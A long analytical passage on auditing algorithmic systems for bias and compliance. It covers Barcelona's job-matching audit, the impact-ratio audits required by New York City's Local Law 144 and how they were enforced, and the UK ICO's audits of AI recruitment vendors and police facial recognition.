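A simple check of the shortlists would have caught much of what Eticas found if someone had broken the figures down. The ratios for the four age groups were 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77, so a single ratio for all five years would probably have passed, but separate ratios for full-time and mid-salary jobs would have failed. The agency could have calculated these in a spreadsheet, without interviews, source code or a map of seven stages.

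Galdón-Clavell lists five disparities that don't show up in the overall hiring figures, and three of them (mid-salary jobs, full-time jobs and older women) are of this simple kind. Detecting the other two requires the salaries of the vacancies and official statistics on the city's workforce. Mapping the process was still useful because it showed that analysts draw up the shortlists. Without it, an auditor could easily have blamed the software for the ratio of 0.758.

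An auditor who breaks the figures down by twenty sectors, several age groups and three salary bands will sometimes find a ratio below 0.8 by chance, especially in small groups. It helps to choose the important comparisons beforehand, or to check whether a surprising gap reappears in the next year's data.

### The missing candidates over 55

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active workforce, but Eticas found none in the data. Galdón-Clavell offers three explanations. Older people may never have registered, employers' requirements or analysts' searches may have excluded them, or someone may have cut off the ages when preparing the data. In her summary, however, she calls age-related exclusion "evident".

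An error in the data is the most likely explanation for the absence of over-55s. Discrimination usually makes a group rare, and it would be strange for it to remove the group entirely from half a million entries. Even if over-55s had made up only 1% of the entries, there would have been about 5,000 of them. The 46-to-55 group had the highest shortlisting rate, so the service was not avoiding people close to the missing ages. It is hard to believe that everyone in that group stopped using the service on reaching 55 and that nobody older ever joined.

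Other evidence about the agency is suggestive but inconclusive. Barcelona City Council (2021) reported that 39% of people using the agency's job-guidance service were aged 25 to 39 and 41% were 40 to 54, so about a fifth were younger or older. Barcelona City Council's *Barcelona Activa opts for direct work contracts with companies* (2023) states that over-45s were the largest group to find work through another of the agency's programmes in 2022. Neither source counts the over-55s separately, and both describe services other than the one Eticas audited.

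The agency could check this by counting candidates by year of birth in the original database. If the older candidates are there, the fault lies in the copy that Eticas analysed. If they are missing there too, the agency could check whether the registration form rejects their ages, which would be a serious case of exclusion.

### Applicants, platform or staff

The gaps in shortlisting could come from the mix of candidates, from TalentClue's filtering or from the analysts' choices. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the data cannot separate these causes. But she argues that the gap in full-time jobs cannot reflect candidates' preferences, because analysts do the matching.

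Barcelona Activa's description of the service suggests that candidates' preferences could affect who is shortlisted. Its staff send the job offer to the candidates they find, and anyone who rejects it is "discarded" from that selection process. Candidates can also sign up for advertised jobs themselves, according to *¿Buscas trabajo?*, the agency's training session for job seekers. If more women than men turned down full-time jobs, perhaps because of childcare, their shortlisting rate could fall even if the analysts and the software treated everyone alike. The agency's web page dates from 2023, and the service may have worked differently in earlier years, but the audit doesn't firmly rule out preferences as an explanation.

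Education could also explain part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted people with higher qualifications 40% to 42% less often than people with a secondary certificate, possibly because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up around 60% of several of the higher categories but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. Suppose two equally large groups have these shares of women, and analysts shortlist 15% of the people with a secondary certificate and 9% of the more qualified group, treating women and men with the same education identically. Overall, 11.3% of women and 12.7% of men would be shortlisted, a ratio of 0.89. A preference for less educated candidates might still be indirect discrimination if the agency or the employer could not justify it, but the remedy would be different from retraining a biased analyst or replacing the software.

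To divide up the causes, the agency would need to save five things for each vacancy:

- the qualified candidates in the database on the day of the search
- the keywords, filters and sorting order
- the profiles that TalentClue returned, in order
- the analyst's choices and reasons, with candidates' refusals recorded separately
- the employer's decision

Suppose these records show 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men for a group of vacancies. TalentClue returns 400 of the women and 500 of the men, a women-to-men ratio of 0.80. The analysts choose half of each group, so 200 women and 250 men receive an offer. Twenty women and ten men decline, which leaves 180 women and 240 men on the shortlists, an overall ratio of 0.75. Most of the gap arose in the search.

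The search combines the analyst's keywords with the vendor's matching rules. The agency could separate their effects by repeating saved searches with different words, such as *camarera* as well as *camarero*. It could also assign similar vacancies to analysts at random. If some analysts' shortlists consistently included fewer women, their choices would be the likely reason, since random assignment would have given them all similar vacancies and candidates. Interviewing analysts or observing their searches could have suggested where to look first, but Galdón-Clavell reports doing neither.

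### A gap that changed from year to year

The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more candidates were competing for each job.

The gap narrowed partly because the overall rate fell. If there were about as many women as men, the rates in 2017 were roughly 14.8% for women and 21.3% for men, a ratio of 0.69. By 2022 they were about 8.4% and 9.7%, a ratio of 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap would still have halved to about 3.3 points. Women's relative chances therefore improved, but by less than the fall in the gap from 6.5 to 1.3 points suggests.

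An auditor using the 0.8 threshold would have failed the service in 2017 and passed it in 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no documented retraining of the software or deliberate attempt to close the gap. But the vendor keeps its matching rules secret, so it could have changed them without the agency knowing. The candidates, vacancies and analysts may also have changed.

She recommends that operators monitor these figures continuously, with help from independent evaluators where needed. The advice is sensible, though firms such as Eticas stand to gain from it. An agency with decent records could calculate a quarterly ratio itself. The pooled figure of 0.758 for full-time jobs covers all five years, so it does not show how large that gap was at the end of the period.

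### What has changed since 2022

By early December 2026, neither the city nor TalentClue's vendor appeared to have responded publicly to the audit. When the audit came out, its data were almost four years old and the service had changed.

In December 2022, three months after the audit's data end, the city adopted a protocol for its algorithmic systems, *Definició de metodologies de treball i protocols* (Barcelona City Council, 2022). Its section on procurement covers a system's quality, its transparency and the rights to its data, all matters on which Barcelona Activa had too little information about TalentClue. The audit does not establish whether the city has applied the protocol to TalentClue. A city strategy for AI, published in March 2026, includes transparent use and continuing compliance among its aims (Barcelona City Council, 2026). In April 2025, Barcelona Activa launched an employment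 website with an AI assistant that suggests jobs to match people's skills and interests (Barcelona City Council, 2025).

Barcelona Activa's current rules for employers, the *Protocolo para la gestión de las ofertas*, address two of the weaknesses that Eticas identified. They ban vacancies that discriminate by age, sex, nationality or other characteristics, and require companies to report the result of each selection process. A company that does not report back may be unable to post new vacancies for three months. The 2025 version already contained these rules, so they were not a reaction to the audit. If employers comply, the agency will have much better evidence on who gets hired. The rules do not require analysts to record their keywords, their filters or their reasons for rejecting a candidate.

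## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

Barcelona Activa cooperated with its auditors by choice, but New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and to publish the results. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law to require such audits of commercial software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly enforces consumer law, wrote the rules and began enforcing them in July 2023.

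### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that employers use to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion, if it produces a "simplified output" such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to an office there.

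The department's rules make the definition much narrower. A computer must have worked out at least some of the inputs or their weights, so a formula whose weights a manager chose by hand is exempt. The rules also limit "substantially assist" to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

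Only people who have applied for a specific job count as candidates. Software that searches a database for people to invite is exempt, so many of the searches in Barcelona would not have needed an audit.

Suppose two companies buy the same software, which scores applicants from 1 to 10. At the first company, the score counts for 40% of an applicant's total, and experience and a written test count for 30% each, so the company needs an audit. The second company weights all three equally, so it doesn't. The software's score could still determine who gets an interview there. If nearly everyone gets 7 or 8 for experience and for the test, while the software's scores cover the full range, most of the difference between applicants' totals comes from the software.

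Whether the law applies therefore depends on the organisational context, but no independent person has to examine that context. Companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules, some of which came from organisations that members of the research team belonged to. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

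### What employers must calculate and publish

The employer or employment agency is responsible for the audit. A vendor may commission one for its customers, but each employer must make sure that a valid audit exists. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the software. Nor can the auditor work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The department does not approve or license auditors.

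If the software selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor does this for the two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the fourteen combinations of sex with those categories, for a total of up to 23 impact ratios.

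An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the department's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The software selected 7 out of 17 of them, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because a single selection changes the ratio so much, there is a good statistical reason to omit it. But if every auditor does so, no ratios will be published for the smallest groups. The summary must still give the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

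Auditors normally use records of real applicants. They may pool records from several employers that use the same software, but an employer that already uses the software must contribute its own records. If there are too few records for a meaningful calculation, auditors may use test data instead. They must not guess applicants' race or sex.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the audit's date, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it began using the software. At least ten business days before using the software, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and what characteristics the software assesses. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

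The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using unaudited software counts as a separate violation.

These fines are for failing to audit, publish or notify. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. In another of the department's examples, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that ratio and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking anti-discrimination law, which other agencies enforce.

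### What the ratios leave out

Auditors don't have to interview recruiters, watch them work, read their training material or find out how often they depart from the software's recommendation. When software selects people, the selection rate under the rules is based on those who move forward "after use of" the tool, so it may include recruiters' decisions as well as the software's, and the published ratio doesn't separate them.

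When software scores applicants, the published impact ratio can fail to reflect whom the employer selects. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio, which compares those shares, is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33. The law does not require anyone to calculate this second ratio.

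The required calculations also leave out age and disability. It is illegal for employers to discriminate on either ground, but an audit under this law could find nothing wrong with software that rejected everyone over 50.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus popular internship providers. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites.

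Students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Students who found no audit had clicked through 19 pages on average.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided theirs was exempt. Others may have sent notices by email, hidden the audit in an obscure part of their website or ignored the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". They also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

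The sample mostly covers employers of graduates, and the search took place within months of the law taking effect. Compliance may differ among employers of warehouse or restaurant workers. But a larger study would still face the main difficulty, because nobody outside a company knows how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers may have been more willing to publish good results. Several auditors told the research team's colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8.

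An employer has a reason to hide a bad audit, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and argue that a lawsuit could cost much more. If the department rarely checks, the expected fine for hiding the audit is close to zero, whereas publishing it makes the evidence public.

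### What 116 published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. There is no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching websites. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so only people who had saved a copy still had the earlier results.

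Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, while Wright and colleagues found that nine out of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Both can be true because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex combined.

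Auditors calculated the ratio differently. The department's rules require them to divide each group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio exceeded 1, generally because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. In one case the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. If the groups are large enough, random scores will give them all roughly the same rate, regardless of how the software treats real applicants.

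If a vendor's audit pools data from twenty employers, the combined result can hide a low ratio at one of them. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data behind an employer's audit came from that employer. Several large companies, including the airline JetBlue and the drugmaker Pfizer, had posted audits of the same vendor's tools that seemed to share some results.

Some companies described their audit results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group.

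### What missing applicants can do to a ratio

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the calculations leave these applicants out. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the lowest and highest rates a group could have if all the missing applicants belonged to it:

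selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ group's rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

The lower limit assumes that the software selected none of the missing applicants, and the upper limit that it selected them all.

Suppose software selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 90 of 200 women (45%), and another 100 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio is 0.90. In the table, the men's rate stays at 50% and only the assumption about the applicants of unstated sex changes.

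| Missing applicants who are women | How many of them the software selected | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | – | 90 ÷ 200 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All 100 | None | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% | 0.60 |
| All 100 | All | 190 ÷ 300 = 63% | 1.27 |
| 50 | None | 90 ÷ 250 = 36% | 0.72 |
| 50 | All | 140 ÷ 250 = 56% | 1.12 |

The researchers applied the method to the published audits. In the extreme case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

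These two percentages are limits, not estimates of how many tools are biased. The applicants who leave a question blank are very unlikely to all be women whom the software rejected. In a more ordinary case, 50 of the missing applicants would be women and 50 would be men, and the software would have selected 15 of the women and 25 of the men. The true selection rates would then be 42% for women and 50% for men, and the ratio would fall only from 0.90 to 0.84. But if 1,000 applicants were missing, in the same proportions, the ratio would fall to 0.69.

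Auditors could reduce the uncertainty a little with almost no extra work, because the employer knows whether it selected each of these applicants even though it doesn't know their sex. In the ordinary case above, the software selected 40% of the applicants who left the question blank and 47.5% of the others. A gap like this suggests that the missing applicants differ from the rest, though it does not prove bias. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report such rates, which the law does not currently require.

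### What the auditors said

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the new audits, most of them auditors or compliance advisers. The researchers had sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined. Many interviewees also sell broader services, so they would benefit from stricter rules. But they were well placed to describe what happens before an audit appears on a website.

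Getting the data was a major obstacle. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but vendors often hold the records and have no obligation to share them. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors also made this harder, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Barcelona Activa had the same trouble getting data from TalentClue's vendor.

The rules give so little guidance on choosing data that, according to one auditor, an auditor acting in bad faith could pick rows that "would give stellar results". Some auditors reported that people in the industry still inferred race or sex from names despite the ban on doing so. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is female.

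They also disagreed about what independence means. Some thought an auditor could advise a client on reducing bias, and others thought this would compromise the audit. In some companies, another department had carried out the audit, although the rules bar a company's employees from doing so.

Yet most auditors liked the purpose of the law. One compared it to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Several saw the audit as a way to start a conversation about how a company uses AI. One said some clients gave auditors limited data at first but became fully open once early results showed a problem.

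### The State Comptroller audits the department

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined how well the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The audit assessed the department as an organisation, covering its procedures, records, expertise and handling of complaints.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest summary of the State Comptroller's audit. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits under the law and so gains from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's auditors interviewed officials at the department, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, read the department's policies, and tested the complaints process by using it.

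The auditors called 311, the city's line for reporting problems, with test complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. Operators often sent the callers to other agencies, and one told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the system as complaints about hiring software.

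Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had received very few real complaints. Lost calls cannot fully explain this, because even if three in four telephone complaints were lost, fixing the hotline would roughly quadruple the number, which might still be very few. Applicants mostly cannot know that an employer used unaudited software, since an employer that skips the audit may well skip the notice too.

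The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results.

Much of the difference probably arose because the department's reviewers had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the technology office, which could have helped with technical questions. But the 17 violations are only potential, and several could concern the same company, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

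The list of companies came from the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of the team behind *Auditing the Audits* work. All 32 companies had published something, so the review could not detect employers that had used covered software and published nothing. To find those employers, the department would have to ask companies what software they use and how much weight they give it.

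### The department's reply and the change of leadership

Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had defended the department's approach before a city council committee in June 2025, before the Comptroller published findings. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. She said it had consulted the technology office when writing the rules, met businesses and civil rights groups, and chosen an "education-first approach".

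In its reply to the Comptroller, the department cited its limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak because the department relied mainly on complaints, most test complaints made by telephone did not reach it, and its own review had covered only companies that had published audits.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether companies renew their audits each year. It also agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations, where appropriate, to help judge whether an employer had been right to exempt itself.

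The department refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it did not rule out reviewing some. Where employers publish nothing, these refusals matter more than the department's promises, because a better complaints process won't help applicants who don't know they have something to complain about.

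Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's November advice to companies, the city has since given the department more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities, along with prices and subscriptions, and the firm advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. In August, Washington Legal Foundation still referred to "quiet enforcement activity" under Local Law 144 but warned employers that this could change quickly.

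New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees.

### The case for a narrow requirement

The best argument for the law's approach is that outsiders can check the figures it requires. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits, notice impossible ratios and recalculate the results for missing applicants because every auditor had to report similar figures. A narrow requirement also takes less work to meet. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their firm built to automate compliance, whereas the same firm's study of Barcelona's job-matching service had to follow a process through seven stages.

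The law sets a minimum, and auditors can do more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, for instance, adapted its criterion audit to this law and went beyond the required calculation. But a client that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work.

The law may also have changed employers' behaviour without being enforced. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers in the city stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Dropping the tools could protect applicants from biased software, or leave them with equally biased recruiters whom nobody audits.

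Experience with the law suggests that even a simple calculation can leave considerable room for dispute. Auditors chose different comparison groups, and when two public bodies reviewed the same 32 companies, one found one problem and the other found 17. Cen and Alur observe that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. More precise rules could fix much of this while keeping the requirement narrow. They could require auditors to calculate ratios at the cut-off an employer actually uses, show the employer's own data separately from pooled data, and state how much missing applicants could change the result.

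Accurate impact ratios would not help where employers exempt themselves from the law. Wright and colleagues propose that the law should cover any software that scores or ranks job applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the output. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. If both proposals were adopted, a missing audit would be evidence of a violation. Neither proposal would require auditors to interview recruiters.

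A wider definition would still not cover what recruiters do with the scores. An employer could partly address this by reporting its cut-off, the share of recommendations that recruiters overruled, and the impact ratio before and after recruiters' decisions. Starting with large employers would make sense, because small ones would have too few applicants for reliable figures.

Connecticut and Illinois have since chosen different approaches, which Washington Legal Foundation compares with the city's. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows parts of the New York framework but requires notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives companies a reason to run tests without requiring them to publish the results. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory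 effect on employment decisions, whatever weight the employer gives to the output. A rejected applicant in Illinois does not have to show that the score counted for more than any other criterion, but she has no published ratios to check for signs of bias.

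## The UK data protection regulator's audits of recruiters and police

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, sends its own staff to audit companies and public bodies, whereas employers in New York find and pay their own auditors. Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use and keep information about people, so the ICO's auditors ask about training, record-keeping and the responsibilities of senior staff as well as software.

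### How the ICO carries out an audit

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can audit an organisation that consents (section 129) or serve an assessment notice that makes the audit compulsory (section 146). It can fine an organisation that ignores a notice. It generally seeks consent first. The companies behind the recruitment tools and the police in South Wales, Gwent, Essex and West Yorkshire all consented to their audits.

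The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) describes the method. The ICO analyses the risks in how the organisation handles personal data, drawing on its own intelligence and any concerns the organisation raises, and agrees with the organisation which areas to cover. Auditors then review selected policies and records, interview selected staff in person and remotely, and watch demonstrations of the technology. The published summary doesn't give the number or roles of the people interviewed, or explain who selected them. At North, the invented benefits office, the manager's choice of interviewees made officers seem far more willing to overrule the software than they were.

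The ICO's auditors grade how well an organisation's procedures secure compliance, on a scale of high, reasonable, limited and very limited assurance. "Reasonable" is the second-best grade, whereas in financial auditing "reasonable assurance" means that the auditor is highly confident in the conclusion.

The ICO makes a recommendation for each weakness and gives it a priority. "Urgent" means a clear and immediate risk to the organisation's ability to comply with the law, "high" means the organisation should act at the earliest opportunity, and "medium" and "low" allow more time. The recommendations are advice, which the organisation can accept, partly accept or reject. The ICO has separate powers to order changes.

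### The recruitment audits

From August 2023 to May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. ICO (2024) describes the number of companies only as "several". The audits excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as software that analyses faces or voices (Inside Privacy, *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*). The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes (Hunton, *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*), and the companies accepted every recommendation in full or in part.

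Some tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics, according to BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). Barcelona's job-matching software had a similar filter for sex and age. The UK auditors also found that some vendors collected more personal information than they needed, and Hunton lists a lack of accuracy testing among the weaknesses.

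A vendor can have a good reason to guess candidates' ethnicity, because it needs this information to check whether its tool treats ethnic groups equally. But names are a poor guide to ethnicity, as the first investigations of Dutch student grants showed, and New York forbids its auditors to rely on such guesses. The vendor can instead ask candidates directly. This collects more sensitive data, but it is compatible with advice to collect less if the vendor makes the question voluntary, uses the answers only for testing and keeps them away from recruiters.

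The ICO's audits and New York's bias audits produce very different information. New York requires impact ratios but does not require auditors to check for excess data. The ICO examines how vendors handle data, and its summary of results across the whole group does not give job applicants selection rates they could compare between tools. A vendor could publish excellent ratios while keeping millions of people's profiles without their knowledge, or have very good privacy notices and a tool that rarely recommends women.

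The audits covered developers and suppliers, so they also could not establish how individual recruiters used the output. The ICO partly addressed this with its guidance *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment* (2024), which sets out questions for employers to ask before they buy a tool, so that they can get clear assurances from the vendor. Barcelona Activa would have benefited from asking such questions about TalentClue.

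In its June 2025 strategy, the ICO promised to review how the recruitment industry uses automated decision-making, Local Government Lawyer reported. The strategy also committed the ICO to auditing the police.

### High assurance in South Wales and Gwent

British police use facial recognition in three ways. In live use, cameras scan people walking past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software calculates a similarity score, and if the score reaches a set threshold, officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. In retrospective use, staff search a database for a face from an existing image, such as one from a shop's security camera. In operator-initiated use, an officer scans someone's face with a handheld device.

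The ICO published its first audit of police facial recognition in August 2025. The audit covered live use in South Wales and retrospective use in both South Wales and Gwent, and rated each area high assurance overall. The auditors found that South Wales Police could show where its watchlist images came from and had lawful grounds for using them. The force told the public about the cameras and had consulted the appropriate people for its impact assessments. For retrospective searches, both forces reviewed every use afterwards and reported statistics to oversight meetings.

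The individual ratings behind the overall ones varied. For live use, 80% were high, 17% reasonable and 3% limited. For retrospective use, only 64% were high, 30% were reasonable, 3% limited and 3% very limited, the lowest possible rating. The retrospective percentages would fit 33 ratings, with one very limited. The published summary doesn't identify that one.

The audit produced 17 recommendations, six on live use and eleven on retrospective use. Two were high priority and none were urgent. The areas for improvement listed in the summary are nearly all about paperwork: inconsistent records of how long the forces keep data, policies overdue for review and documents without proper version numbers. The rating looks well deserved if an inconsistent retention period was the most serious fault in live use, but readers can't check this because the summary doesn't show which problems were high priority.

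Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* points out that the audit did not focus on the technology itself. The ICO included fairness and accuracy in the scope, and its auditors watched demonstrations. But a demonstration shows how staff operate a system, while measuring error rates takes many trials with people of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds. ICO (2025) described the audit as a snapshot of two forces that did not amount to approval for others.

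### Five forces and 107 recommendations

The ICO next audited Essex Police and Leicestershire Police. Essex had paused its live cameras before the auditors came because it had found possible problems with accuracy and bias. At Leicestershire the ICO examined only retrospective searches, since the force was not using live cameras. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO called for all forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the software's design, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. An audit of West Yorkshire Police followed in June 2026.

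In August 2026 the ICO summarised its audits of five police forces' use of facial recognition. Compliance was "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Forces needed to clarify senior responsibility, improve training, keep better records of where images came from and who received them, check accuracy and reduce the risk of bias. As in South Wales and Gwent, forces complied better in live use than in retrospective use, Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports. The forces fully or partly accepted all 107 recommendations.

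South Wales and Gwent, which were audited first, received only 17 of these recommendations if the total counts their joint audit once. The other three forces would then have received 90, or an average of 30 each. The ICO warns against comparing its audit reports because it tailors the scope to each organisation, and a missing version number adds as much to the count as a missing bias test. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the first two forces were unusually well prepared.

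### The academic scorecard

In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, published three years before the ICO gave South Wales Police its high rating, the Cambridge researcher Radiya-Dixit (2022) examined three deployments of facial recognition: South Wales Police's trial of live cameras, its trial on officers' phones, and the live trials of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). None of the three met the audit's standards. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) then presented the audit at an academic conference.

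The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Audit Scorecard* (2022) is a tool that outsiders can use to audit police use of live, retrospective or phone-based facial recognition in England and Wales. Its standards draw on existing research and on comments from academics, government, civil society groups and police organisations. The criteria combine ethics with law and cover equality and freedom of expression and assembly as well as privacy, so a police force could comply with data protection law and still fail the audit.

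The scorecard is meant for people without inside access, who can give credit only for safeguards that leave some public trace. If a force trains its officers well but publishes nothing about it, an outsider may be unable to tell it apart from a force that does no training. Radiya-Dixit and Neff treat this as useful, because the audit reveals what is not transparent. That is a fair point about accountability, but a fail for lack of published evidence is weaker grounds for believing that the safeguard does not exist.

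### Why the verdicts differ

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the live trial in South Wales unlawful, after a challenge by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned. The court found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, that the impact assessment was inadequate, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. By 2025 the force had had five years to correct these faults.

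| Assessment | What it examined | Judged against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal, 2020 | South Wales's live trial | Human rights, data protection and equality law | Unlawful |
| Radiya-Dixit and Neff | Early trials in South Wales and London | Their own legal and ethical standards | All three failed |
| ICO, 2025 | Live and retrospective use in South Wales, retrospective use in Gwent | Data protection law | High assurance |

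The academics and the ICO probably disagree about South Wales Police in large part because they examined different periods. The academics studied early trials, while the ICO studied an established programme with rewritten policies. The rest of the disagreement comes from their different criteria and evidence. If the ICO had used the academics' scorecard in 2025, the force would surely have done better than in 2022, though it might still have failed on criteria outside data protection law. Nobody has published such a comparison, so it isn't possible to say how much each cause contributed.

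Verdicts on the Met's use of live facial recognition differ in a similar way. In 2026 a court decided that the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains effective safeguards, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The court ruled on the current policy, while the academics had examined trials that ended in 2019.

Those trials used a threshold of 0.55. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, later tested the software. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted that the results imply the software would have worked less well for Black people than for white people at this threshold. Changing the threshold can therefore alter how fairly a system works even if the policy, training and impact assessment stay the same, so an auditor needs to record the threshold in use and check it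 against test results.

### What the auditors did not ask

ICO research found that the public most often named accuracy (53%) as a priority for regulating police facial recognition, ahead of officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%). The best evidence on accuracy has come from tests by other organisations. Essex Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory and Cambridge University to test its system. Computer Weekly reported in March 2026 that the Cambridge study found the system was more likely to correctly identify men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups.

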